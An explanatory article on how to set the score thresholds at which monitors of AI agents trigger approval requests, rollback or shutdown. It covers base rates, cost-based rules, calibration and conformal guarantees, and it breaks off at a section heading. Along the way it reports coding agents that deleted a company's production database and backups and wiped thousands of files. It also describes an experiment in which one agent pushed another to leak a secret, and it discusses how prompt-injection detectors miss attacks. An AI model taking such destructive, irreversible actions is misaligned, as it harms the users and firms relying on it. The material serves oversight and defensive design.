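# How to set the thresholds that trigger approval, rollback and shutdown in AI systems

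## What a safety trigger is and what its threshold decides

A runtime safety trigger is a rule that turns a measurement of a running AI system into an automatic response. Such rules have become more important with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that run commands, edit files and operate other software on someone's behalf. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which automated monitoring follows the agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or refers the matter to a person. Someone has to decide in advance how anomalous the behaviour must be to trigger a response.

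In one example, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's files). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the monitor in the company's coding agent, adapts this example from an internal incident log.

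Suppose a monitor checks the delete command before it runs. The monitor in *HARDE* (2026) is a language model that receives the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed action. It returns "allow" or "block" along with a suspicion score from 0 (clearly appropriate) to 100 (clearly concerning or deceptive). Say the delete command scores 70. The system can let it run, hold it and ask the user, let it run and undo the deletion later, or stop the agent.

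The score is the number a monitor gives to an action, a session or a whole model version, and a higher score means more suspicion. (Some monitors reverse the scale, such as the one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which raises an alarm when the score drops below a limit.) The threshold is the score at or above which an automatic response starts. A trigger consists of a score, a threshold and a response. The same delete command, scored by the same monitor, waits for approval if the threshold is 60 but goes through if it is 80.

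Some monitors have no numeric threshold to adjust. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode outputs yes or no, so Anthropic used the prompt to make it more cautious, telling the fast first check to "err on the side of blocking". That instruction acts like a low threshold, but nobody can adjust it by a measured amount.

### Asking, undoing, stopping

When the alarm is false, asking a human for approval does little more than delay the action and use some of the reviewer's attention. When the alarm is real, asking can prevent all of the harm, since the action has not happened yet. But a reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that past some point more requests make the system less safe because the reviewer tires.

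Rollback undoes work after it has been done. An operator restores files from a snapshot or puts the previous version of a model back into service. If the alarm was false, rollback discards good work done since the snapshot. Even if the alarm was correct, some actions can't be undone. Partnership on AI lists payments, sent messages and deleted or overwritten data among the irreversible actions, and deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives elsewhere. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms, with a single call to the company's cloud provider. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as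 the live data, and that the backup the company could still use was three months old.

Stopping an agent prevents only the harm that would have come after the alarm. At PocketOS the whole deletion took nine seconds and one command, so a stop after that command would have saved nothing. A stop can prevent more of the harm when the failure is slower. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code wiped a developer's files at that speed, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces to links that make one folder appear inside another. If the deletions ran at an even pace, a stop after ten seconds would have spared about nine-tenths of the files. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports an even slower failure, in which an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user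 and company data in March 2026 and two hours passed before anyone caught it.

When a false alarm stops a task, the rest of the task is lost, which may be hours of work. The actual loss depends on what happens after the alarm. In auto mode, a blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. The software stops the agent and turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, found that sending alarms to a scripted recovery routine, instead of stopping and resetting the robot, cut the excess cost by factors of 3.1 to 13.4.

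The choice of response therefore depends as much on whether an action can be reversed as on how suspicious it looks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and sending irreversible, external or unfamiliar ones to a person. An operator can also attach several triggers to one score, for example asking a person at 40 and stopping at 90, because a needless question is much less disruptive than a needless stop.

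### Four outcomes and one rare event

A trigger either fires or doesn't, and the action is either safe or unsafe, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented but plausible case in which agents take 1,000,000 actions and 1 in 10,000 is unsafe. The trigger fires on 1 percent of the safe actions and misses 10 percent of the unsafe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
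|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 90 (correct alarms) | 9,999 (false alarms) |
| Trigger stays silent | 10 (misses) | 989,901 (correct silence) |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases on which the trigger fires, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1 percent. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases on which it does not fire, here 10 out of 100. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 90 percent. The base rate is the share of all cases that are unsafe, here 0.01 percent. Precision is the share of alarms raised on unsafe cases. It uses only the top row, where 90 out of 10,089 is about 0.9 percent. A reviewer would open about 112 alarms for each unsafe action found.

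That result surprises people, who tend to hear "1 percent false positives" as "99 percent of alarms are right". With *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When *b* is tiny, the term with *f* is much larger than the others. In the example, catching every unsafe action would raise precision only to 1 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent, with the miss rate unchanged, would raise it to 47 percent.

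Security engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that an operator would tolerate a system if half its alarms were false. There were no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, where operators mostly stopped trusting devices with that many false alarms.

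Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* that between 39.4 and 57.9 percent of agent monitors' alarms were false across four pairings of monitor and benchmark data set. Benchmarks usually contain a far larger share of unsafe cases than ordinary traffic does, so the same monitors would probably raise a much higher proportion of false alarms in daily use.

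The table also assumes that somebody can tell safe from unsafe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports only moderate agreement among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by hand, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Any error rate based on such labels depends on who did the labelling, because reviewers may disagree about whether an alarm was false.

### What moving the threshold can and cannot change

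Lowering the threshold makes the trigger fire on more cases, both safe and unsafe, so misses fall and false alarms rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the trigger never fires, and ends at the top right, where the trigger always fires. If the score can't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones, the curve follows the diagonal between those corners. A good score produces a curve that bends towards the top left, where the trigger would catch every unsafe case and never fire on a safe one.

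Each threshold corresponds to one point on this curve, called the operating point, which gives the false-positive rate and miss rate at that threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve, but improving the curve itself requires a better score.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) shows how large the second effect can be. In its experiment, one AI agent pressed another, over up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret its operator had told it to keep. Raghav scored each of the target's model calls before the call produced any output, using a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. At a threshold that flagged 5.5 percent of calls in episodes where the target kept the secret, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls. A general-purpose text monitor with no training on this task, set to flag 4.8 percent of those calls,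 caught 10. Lowering the text monitor's threshold would catch more leaks but also raise more false alarms. The probe's advantage came mostly from training on labelled calls, since a simple text classifier trained on the same data ranked calls almost as well.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it, which equals the chance that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). This summary can badly mislead someone setting a threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions. The area was 0.92, but at the threshold chosen to hold false alarms to 5 percent of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The area averages over every threshold, including the many that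 would raise more false alarms than any operator could accept, and a few safe cases with very high scores can push the acceptable threshold above nearly all the unsafe ones. The test set fell two cases short of the minimum that Gao had fixed beforehand, so the zero is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of the monitor's detection rate.

Yan and colleagues found the same limit when they ranked 510 alarms by the monitors' own scores. True and false alarms were mixed throughout the ranking, so raising the threshold in those settings would have discarded real alarms along with the false ones.

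In Anthropic's published figures for one product, a fast check used alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the dangerous actions an agent had attempted in real sessions. After the company added a slower check that reasons about whatever the fast one flags, the system blocked only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of the dangerous ones. The slower check adds a new judgement, so the change is more than a different threshold on the same score, but it shows the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 dangerous actions, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval around it runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent.

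### Per action, per session, per version

A false-positive rate can be interpreted only if the unit being counted is specified. Axelsson's installation produces a million log records a day, which he groups by tens into 100,000 events. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator gets 1,000 false alarms a day if the detector classifies records and 100 if it classifies events.

The right unit for an alarm rate depends on what the alarm triggers. If each alarm sends one action to a reviewer, the rate per action gives the workload. If an alarm stops the agent, the rate per session matters, since one alarm anywhere ends the session. Raghav's threshold flagged 5.5 percent of calls but would have halted 59 percent of the episodes in which the target never leaked anything. Published figures use both units. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about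 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a blocked action. That figure is compatible with the 0.4 percent above because it counts sessions instead of actions, comes from another company's work and includes correct blocks.

A developer deciding whether to withdraw a model is judging a whole version. It may release only a few versions in a year, far too few to estimate a false-positive rate by counting how many good versions were wrongly withdrawn. The evidence has to come from many sessions with both the old version and the new one.

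Even when the unit is settled, a rate can depend on which cases are counted. Raghav scored calls only once the target had read the secret, because it couldn't leak the secret before then. A deployed monitor would also score the earlier calls, and could raise false alarms on them that the experiment didn't measure.

### Where the numbers come from

Developers can't measure all the rates from a single source of data. Safe actions are common, so they can measure the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic; Anthropic used 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. Unsafe actions are rare, so developers either wait for real cases or invent them. Anthropic's full set of checks missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 invented attempts to smuggle data out, a third of its miss rate on 52 real cases. The gap shows how much a miss rate depends on where the test cases come from, although the two sets contain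 different kinds of misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that invented cases are easier to catch in general.

The base rate can only be measured on systems in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. Practitioners at NIST's workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, and the report describes validated methods, and even common terminology, as still at an early stage.

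Other kinds of evidence help with narrower questions. Under stated assumptions, statistical theory can use a labelled sample to put a limit on future errors. Controlled trials can measure how often human reviewers catch a planted danger, and comparisons between releases can show whether a new version behaves worse than the old one. Engineers can set a stopping limit by working back from the damage they are prepared to accept, as builders of older protective systems did. They can also replay the record of a past incident to check whether a proposed threshold would have fired in time. People must still judge how many needless interruptions they would accept to prevent one deletion.

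## Theory: deriving thresholds from costs and base rates

In decision theory, the designer assigns a cost to each kind of mistake and sets the threshold so that the system intervenes whenever intervening has the lower expected cost. Suppose a monitor can either let an action run or stop the agent, and its score is a calibrated probability *p* that the action is unsafe, so about 20 percent of actions scored 0.2 are unsafe. Letting the action run has no cost if it is safe and a high cost if it isn't. Stopping the agent loses some work in either case. The threshold is the value of *p* at which the two options have equal expected costs.

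### The threshold for one response

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general formula. It starts from four costs, one for each outcome a trigger can have. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of correct silence, and C_FN the cost of a miss minus the cost of a correct alarm. Firing wastes C_FP with probability 1 − *p*, and staying silent wastes C_FN with probability *p*. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when *p* × C_FN is at least (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which rearranges to

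*p* ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose an unsafe action does 1,000 units of damage if it runs, and stopping the agent loses 50 units of work whether or not the alarm was right. Then C_FP is 50, C_FN is 1,000 − 50 = 950, and the threshold is 5 percent. Forgetting to subtract the 50 from C_FN would give 4.8 percent, which is nearly the same. But if the damage were only 100, the correct threshold would be 50 percent, and the same mistake would give 33 percent. The subtraction matters most when the response does nearly as much damage as it prevents.

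Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so both can be measured in dollars, minutes or any other shared unit. A ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, so anyone who leaves a calibrated monitor at that common default is treating a needless stop and a lost database as equally bad.

Elkan also warned that all four costs must be measured from the same baseline. With an agent, it is easy to count the value of its useful work twice, as a gain of 50 when a safe action runs and as a loss of 50 when a false alarm stops it. This raises C_FP from 50 to 100 and the threshold from 5 to 9.5 percent.

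The same monitor can have different thresholds for different actions. In Elkan's example of card payments, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent of the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 40 percent, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches 3.8 percent. An agent's operator could similarly set a much lower threshold for deleting a production database than for deleting temporary files.

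### Where the base rate comes in

The formula seems to leave out the base rate, but a calibrated probability already contains it. To bring it into view, let the likelihood ratio be the frequency of a given score among unsafe actions divided by its frequency among safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is unsafe are this ratio multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate. The same cost-minimising rule then becomes: fire when

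likelihood ratio ≥ (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

With the costs above and 1 unsafe action in 10,000, the right-hand side is 9,999/19, or about 526. Stopping the agent is therefore worthwhile only when a score is at least about 526 times as common among unsafe actions as among safe ones. If 1 action in 100 were unsafe, a ratio of about 5 would be enough.

The earlier trigger, which fires on 90 percent of unsafe actions and 1 percent of safe ones, has a likelihood ratio of 90, well short of the 526 needed to justify stopping the agent. In a million actions it raises 10,089 alarms, so stopping the agent each time would lose about 504,000 units of work to prevent 90,000 units of damage.

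A monitor's scores also overstate risk when developers train it on data with a much higher base rate of unsafe cases than real use. If half the training cases are unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an action is unsafe. Where only 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe, the same evidence gives a probability of about 0.09 percent. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the scores, but it assumes that only the base rate has changed, which is a strong assumption once a system is in use.

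### Fixing the false-positive rate instead

An operator who has no agreed costs and no idea of the base rate can use a method that the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the late 1920s and early 1930s. The operator chooses the highest false-positive rate they will accept, usually written α, and then looks for the trigger that misses the fewest unsafe cases within that limit.

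The Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) restates for classifiers, identifies the trigger that catches the most unsafe cases while firing on at most a share α of safe ones. Under mild conditions, this trigger fires when the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off set so that a share α of safe cases lies above it. The cost-based rule also compares the likelihood ratio with a cut-off, so the two rules rank actions identically and differ only in where they set the cut-off.

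The two rules need different information, though. The cost-based rule needs a cost ratio and a probability that is accurate for the traffic the monitor will see. To place a Neyman-Pearson threshold on an existing score, an operator needs only a sample of safe cases, which are plentiful. Labelled unsafe cases are still needed to measure how many the threshold misses. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out that minimising cost puts no explicit limit on the false-positive rate. It adds that setting the rate to α on a sample doesn't guarantee that limit, because the true rate may well be higher.

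The Neyman-Pearson rule does not help with choosing α. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes 0.05 as the long-standing convention in statistical testing. At that level, agents that take a million actions would trigger about 50,000 false alarms.

Operators can test a proposed α by working out the cost ratio it implies. Suppose α is 1 percent, and the threshold falls at a score that is 20 times as common among unsafe actions as among safe ones. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the cost-based rule would choose the same threshold only if a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. An operator who finds that figure absurd should move the threshold. This test is useful because people who can't state a cost directly can often tell whether a proposed one is far too high or too low.

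*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) extends Neyman-Pearson classification to limit both kinds of error. It sets a lower and an upper threshold and leaves the cases between them undecided. The procedure uses counts from labelled safe and unsafe cases and needs no estimate of the base rate. But someone has to handle the undecided cases, and since most traffic is safe, the workload depends mainly on how many safe cases fall between the thresholds.

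### Several responses to one score

Most operators can do more than stop the agent or leave it alone. If an action has probability *p* of being unsafe, the expected cost of each response is (1 − *p*) times its cost when the action is safe, plus *p* times its cost when the action is unsafe. Each expected cost is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the operator chooses the response whose line is lowest at the action's value of *p*. The thresholds are the values of *p* at which the lowest line changes.

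This example uses invented figures and assumes that a shutdown takes effect before the suspicious action runs. One unit is the cost of interrupting someone with one approval request.

| Response | Expected cost | Assumption | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1000*p* | An unsafe action does 1,000 units of damage | below 0.125% |
| Ask for approval | 1 + 200*p* | The reviewer catches 80% of unsafe actions | 0.125% to 13.6% |
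| Roll back | 20 + 60*p* | Undoing costs 20, and 6% of the damage is permanent | 13.6% to 50% |
| Shut down | 50 | The lost session costs 50 | above 50% |

Each threshold is the value of *p* where two neighbouring cost lines cross. The lines for allowing and asking cross when 1000*p* = 1 + 200*p*, so *p* = 1/800. Those for asking and rolling back cross when 1 + 200*p* = 20 + 60*p*, so *p* = 19/140. Those for rolling back and shutting down cross when 20 + 60*p* = 50, so *p* = 1/2.

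The same costs put the shutdown threshold at 5 percent when the only options are "allow" and "shut down". Adding two milder responses raises it to 50 percent. An operator therefore can't work out the shutdown threshold without knowing which other responses are available.

The 10,089 alarms from the earlier trigger each have about a 0.9 percent chance of being real, which puts them in the range for approval. Sending them all to this reviewer would cost about 28,000 units in interruptions and remaining damage, compared with 90,000 for ignoring them and 504,000 for stopping the agent each time.

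If an action can't be undone, as with a payment, rollback costs 20 + 1000*p*, which is always more than the cost of allowing the action. Rollback is therefore never the best option. Approval has the lowest cost when *p* is between 0.125 and 24.5 percent, and shutdown has the lowest cost above that.

The example depends heavily on the reviewer. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of thresholds for clearing a patient, reviewing the case by hand or flagging it, but assumes that manual review makes no errors. Review is then worthwhile when *p* is between (review cost / C_FN) and 1 − (review cost / C_FP). Real reviewers do make errors, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends treating human approval as one more step that can go wrong.

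Suppose the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of unsafe actions, a rate taken from a trial of approval prompts. (The match with the 13.6 percent threshold in the table is a coincidence.) Approval then costs 1 + 864*p*, which is lower than the cost of both allowing the action and rollback only when *p* is between 0.74 and 2.4 percent. The range in which asking makes sense has shrunk from more than 13 percentage points to less than 2. If the catch rate is below about 4.7 percent, there is no such range and the operator should never ask.

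*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) reaches a similar result for a cheap AI agent that can hand a task to a more capable one. At the last step, the cheap agent should hand over when its chance of being right is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the stronger agent's chance of being right, γ is the cost of handing over and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. If the stronger agent is less reliable, the threshold is lower and the cheap agent hands over less often.

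The example still overstates how well the reviewer would perform. It assumes that they never refuse a safe action and that they catch the same share of unsafe actions however many requests they receive, even though their time is limited.

### Raw scores are not probabilities

These cost calculations require a calibrated *p*, and most monitors don't produce one. When a language model scores a deletion at 70 out of 100, nothing ensures that 70 percent of such deletions are unsafe. Kaptein and colleagues build their whole framework on rules that compute the probability of a violation from an agent's steps so far and its proposed next action, but they list calibrating those probabilities as an open problem.

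To check calibration, a developer takes labelled cases not used in training, groups those with similar scores, and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out unsafe. If 1,000 actions scored around 0.70 and 30 of them were unsafe, the score should have been 0.03. A plot of these comparisons is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so an operator who sees a calibrated score of 0.03 still cannot be certain whether that particular action is unsafe.

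Researchers usually report one of two summaries. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and frequency across the groups, weighted by the number of cases in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the case is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.

Both can be badly misleading when unsafe cases are rare. In the example with 100 unsafe actions in a million, a monitor that gave every action a probability of zero would have a near-perfect expected calibration error of 0.0001 but would catch nothing. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) proves a more general version of this for detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. As attacks become rarer, the ones that the detector confidently passes are grouped with so much harmless text that they barely affect the calibration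 error. A developer should therefore also look at the scores of the unsafe cases alone.

Several standard methods can recalibrate a model's scores. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw output by a single number before converting it to a probability, which makes all the probabilities either more or less extreme. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps scores to frequencies. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that applying the cost threshold to a perfectly recalibrated score gives the best decisions possible from that score alone.

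Developers can also choose a threshold without relying on probabilities, by trying each candidate on labelled cases, adding up the costs and keeping the one with the lowest total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) calls this method thresholding. Elkan recommended something similar for classifiers that rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The chosen threshold applies only to one set of costs and one mix of cases, so developers have to repeat the search if either changes.

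In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) show that recalibration may achieve little. They applied temperature scaling to two small prompt-injection classifiers, using 2,000 labelled examples, and tested the result on 47,611 others. At a cut-off of 0.5, the larger classifier missed 93 percent of attacks. Recalibration raised the average probability it gave those missed attacks from 1.1 to 28.7 percent, but its expected calibration error only fell from 0.82 to 0.57. It still missed exactly the same attacks at 0.5, because temperature scaling moves no score across that cut-off and leaves the ranking unchanged.

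Lan and colleagues also passed the classifiers' uncertain cases to a stronger language model. They assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. To get misses down to 1 percent, each system they tested had to send more than 91 percent of inputs for review, at a total cost of about 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input without review would have cost only 0.12 per input, because 88 percent of the test inputs were attacks. If attacks made up 1 input in 10,000, blocking everything would cost about 1 per input and allowing everything about 0.01. Lan and colleagues caution against applying their cost figures to real deployments, and this dependence on the attack rate supports their caution.

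Similar problems appear when the agent itself estimates *p*. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight language models make predictions on tasks such as loan approval and then choose whether to act or hand the case to a person. If a wrong action costs four times as much as a person's time, the model should hand over the case whenever its chance of error exceeds 25 percent. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points won't do so until its actual chance of error exceeds 35 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju proved that the expected cost rises with the size of this bias, whether the model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy.

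In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80 percent against a true 78. They inferred the estimate from how often the model handed cases over. In individual conditions, however, the estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 too high. They also trained a small model to do the cost calculation explicitly. It learned the arithmetic easily, and most of the remaining difficulty was in estimating the probability. It made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, but was about 84 percent correct when the prompt didn't.

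The low scores that matter most for rare harm are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that actions scored at 0.125 percent, the approval threshold in the invented example, are unsafe that often. If the scores were accurate, ten thousand labelled actions with that score would contain about 12 unsafe ones, and a 95 percent interval for the unsafe rate would run from about 0.06 to 0.21 percent. Brom found that a single temperature failed in this kind of tail, where a very lopsided cost ratio had placed the threshold.

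Some designs add a margin below the threshold. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost threshold to recalibrated alerts in security operations centres and also escalates uncertain alerts that fall slightly below it.

### When nobody agrees what a catastrophe costs

Better data can improve the estimate of *p*, but it can't resolve disagreement about C_FN. A company can estimate what a day without its database would cost. For a leak of medical records or an attack on a power grid, sensible people's estimates of the harm may differ by a factor of a hundred, and the threshold changes with the estimate used.

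The sensitivity analysis in the next table shows how much the dispute matters by recalculating the invented example for three levels of damage. The fixed costs stay the same, approval still leaves 20 percent of the damage, and rollback still leaves 6 percent.

| Damage from an unsafe action | Ask from | Roll back from | Shut down from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25% | never | never |
| 1,000 | 0.125% | 13.6% | 50% |
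| 10,000 | 0.0125% | 1.36% | 5% |

In every row, an action with a 2 percent chance of being unsafe calls for at least a question, and one with a 0.005 percent chance can go ahead. At 20 percent, the right response could be a question, a rollback or a shutdown, depending on the row. At 100,000 units of damage, the approval threshold falls to 0.00125 percent, which is below the base rate of 0.01 percent (1 in 10,000). The operator would then have to ask about every action for which the monitor had no information.

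Another reply is to stop pricing the worst outcomes and fix limits on errors according to the kind of rule at stake. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, takes this approach in a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run. It sorts constraints into three classes and requires the designer to write down an operating point for each constraint in advance:

- Hard constraints allow no violations. The operating point is conservative, and the operator accepts the false alarms.
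- Soft constraints allow violations at a stated cost. The operating point should match the measured cost of the violation.
- Escalation constraints hand control to a person. The operating point depends on how many cases the reviewers can handle.

Besanson's sample specification covers an agent that places purchase orders. Ordering from an unverified supplier breaks a hard constraint, which tolerates no false alarms or misses. Daily spending is capped at €500,000 under a soft constraint, which slows the agent down once spending reaches €475,000 and tolerates 5 percent false alarms and 2 percent misses. An order of €50,000 or more goes to a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers within ten minutes.

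Besanson supports the hard class with a short proof. Suppose a risky action brings a gain *G* if it goes well and a penalty *M* if it breaks the rule. The action then has a positive expected value whenever the probability of a violation is below *G*/(*G* + *M*). This is the cost threshold again, with the forgone gain replacing C_FP and the penalty replacing C_FN. However large the penalty, a low enough probability makes the violation worth risking. Someone who accepts that trade-off would call the decision correct, so the proof matters only for violations that no gain could justify. Besanson claims only that such cases exist and are common in regulated work.

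Zero tolerance is realistic when a program can check the rule exactly, as with a limit on order size. A statistical monitor can usually reach zero misses only by flagging nearly every input. The reviewing model in Lan and colleagues' study flagged 98.6 percent of harmless inputs at the threshold where it missed no attacks in its calibration data.

In Besanson's simulation of 1,000 purchase orders, exact checks before each order let through no hard violations, compared with about 27 when auditors reviewed orders only afterwards. When the checks missed 10 percent of violations and the enforcement software failed 5 percent of the time, between three and four violations got through. The simulation is synthetic, so these figures mostly follow from the error rates Besanson chose.

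SARC still uses costs to choose operating points where costs can be assigned, but Besanson's example shows how easily the base rate can be left out. Besanson assigns a cost of 1 to a false alarm and 100 to a miss, and concludes that raising the false-positive rate from 1 to 5 percent is worthwhile if it cuts the miss rate by more than 0.04 percentage points. That is correct only if both rates are shares of all actions. If the false-positive rate is a share of safe actions and the miss rate a share of unsafe ones, the answer also depends on how many actions are unsafe. With 100 unsafe actions in a million, the extra false alarms would cost about 40,000 units, while eliminating every miss would save at most 10,000.

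## Theory: error-rate guarantees from a labelled sample

An operator who would rather limit an error rate than decide how bad each mistake is needs a threshold that keeps the rate within that limit. The operator can't measure the true rate directly, because it depends on every action the monitor will ever score. Statistical methods can instead set the threshold using a calibration set, which is a sample of labelled cases kept apart from the data for training and testing the monitor. These methods guarantee the error rate on future cases, as long as those cases come from the same source as the sample.

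### The plain quantile is too optimistic

The simplest method uses only safe cases. Suppose an operator has 100 of them and wants a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent. The operator sets the threshold just above the sixth-highest score, so the trigger fires on exactly five of the 100.

This threshold fires slightly too often on future cases. If the next safe case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 101. The trigger fires if the new case ranks among the top six, and the chance of that is 6/101, or 5.9 percent. The excess is proportionally larger for stricter limits. With the same 100 cases and a 1 percent limit, the operator would accept one false alarm, and the average true rate would be 2/101, nearly double the limit.

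Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each. In each set, about half the cases were safe. Only about half of the thresholds kept the actual false-positive rate below the 5 percent target. Cross-validation, which averaged the error over five parts of the safe data, did no better.

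### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this optimism by adding one imaginary case. Let *n* be the number of safe calibration cases and *R*(λ) the share of them on which a threshold λ fires. The operator then takes three steps:

1. Choose a limit α on the false-positive rate.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate *n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1/(*n* + 1).
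3. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α.

If the trigger fires on *k* of the *n* cases, the expression in step 2 equals (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). This would be the false-positive rate across all *n* + 1 cases if the trigger also fired on the next safe case. With 100 cases and a 5 percent limit, *k* can be at most 4, because 5/101 is 4.95 percent and 6/101 is 5.94 percent. The threshold therefore moves up to just above the fifth-highest score, and the trigger fires on a new safe case only if that case ranks among the top five of the 101.

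The argument relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling calibration cases and future cases together would not change their joint distribution. It holds however good or bad the monitor is. Even a monitor that assigned scores at random would have a valid threshold, but it would catch only about 5 percent of unsafe actions.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* applies the same formula to monitors of language models. A high score means safety in that paper, so it uses the highest alarm limit that satisfies the formula. If the score runs from 0 to 1, subtracting both the score and the limit from 1 gives the rule above, which uses the lowest suspicion threshold.

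The method can also limit errors other than false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in images of the gut. With 1,000 labelled images and a limit of 10 percent, the model missed an average of 9.87 percent of polyp pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The guarantee requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The total cost of false alarms and misses, which the cost-based rule minimises, doesn't meet this condition because it can fall and then rise as the threshold moves. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss breaks the condition, the method can exceed its limit by almost any amount, up to the largest possible loss. They fix this by replacing each case's loss with its worst value at any more cautious setting. This doesn't help with total cost, because the worst value for a safe action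 is always the full cost of a false alarm, so the bound can never fall below the cost of stopping every action. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this fix with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss, but the paper leaves out the correction for sample size. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantees to losses that break the condition and to settings with several parameters.

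### A bound that holds for most calibration sets

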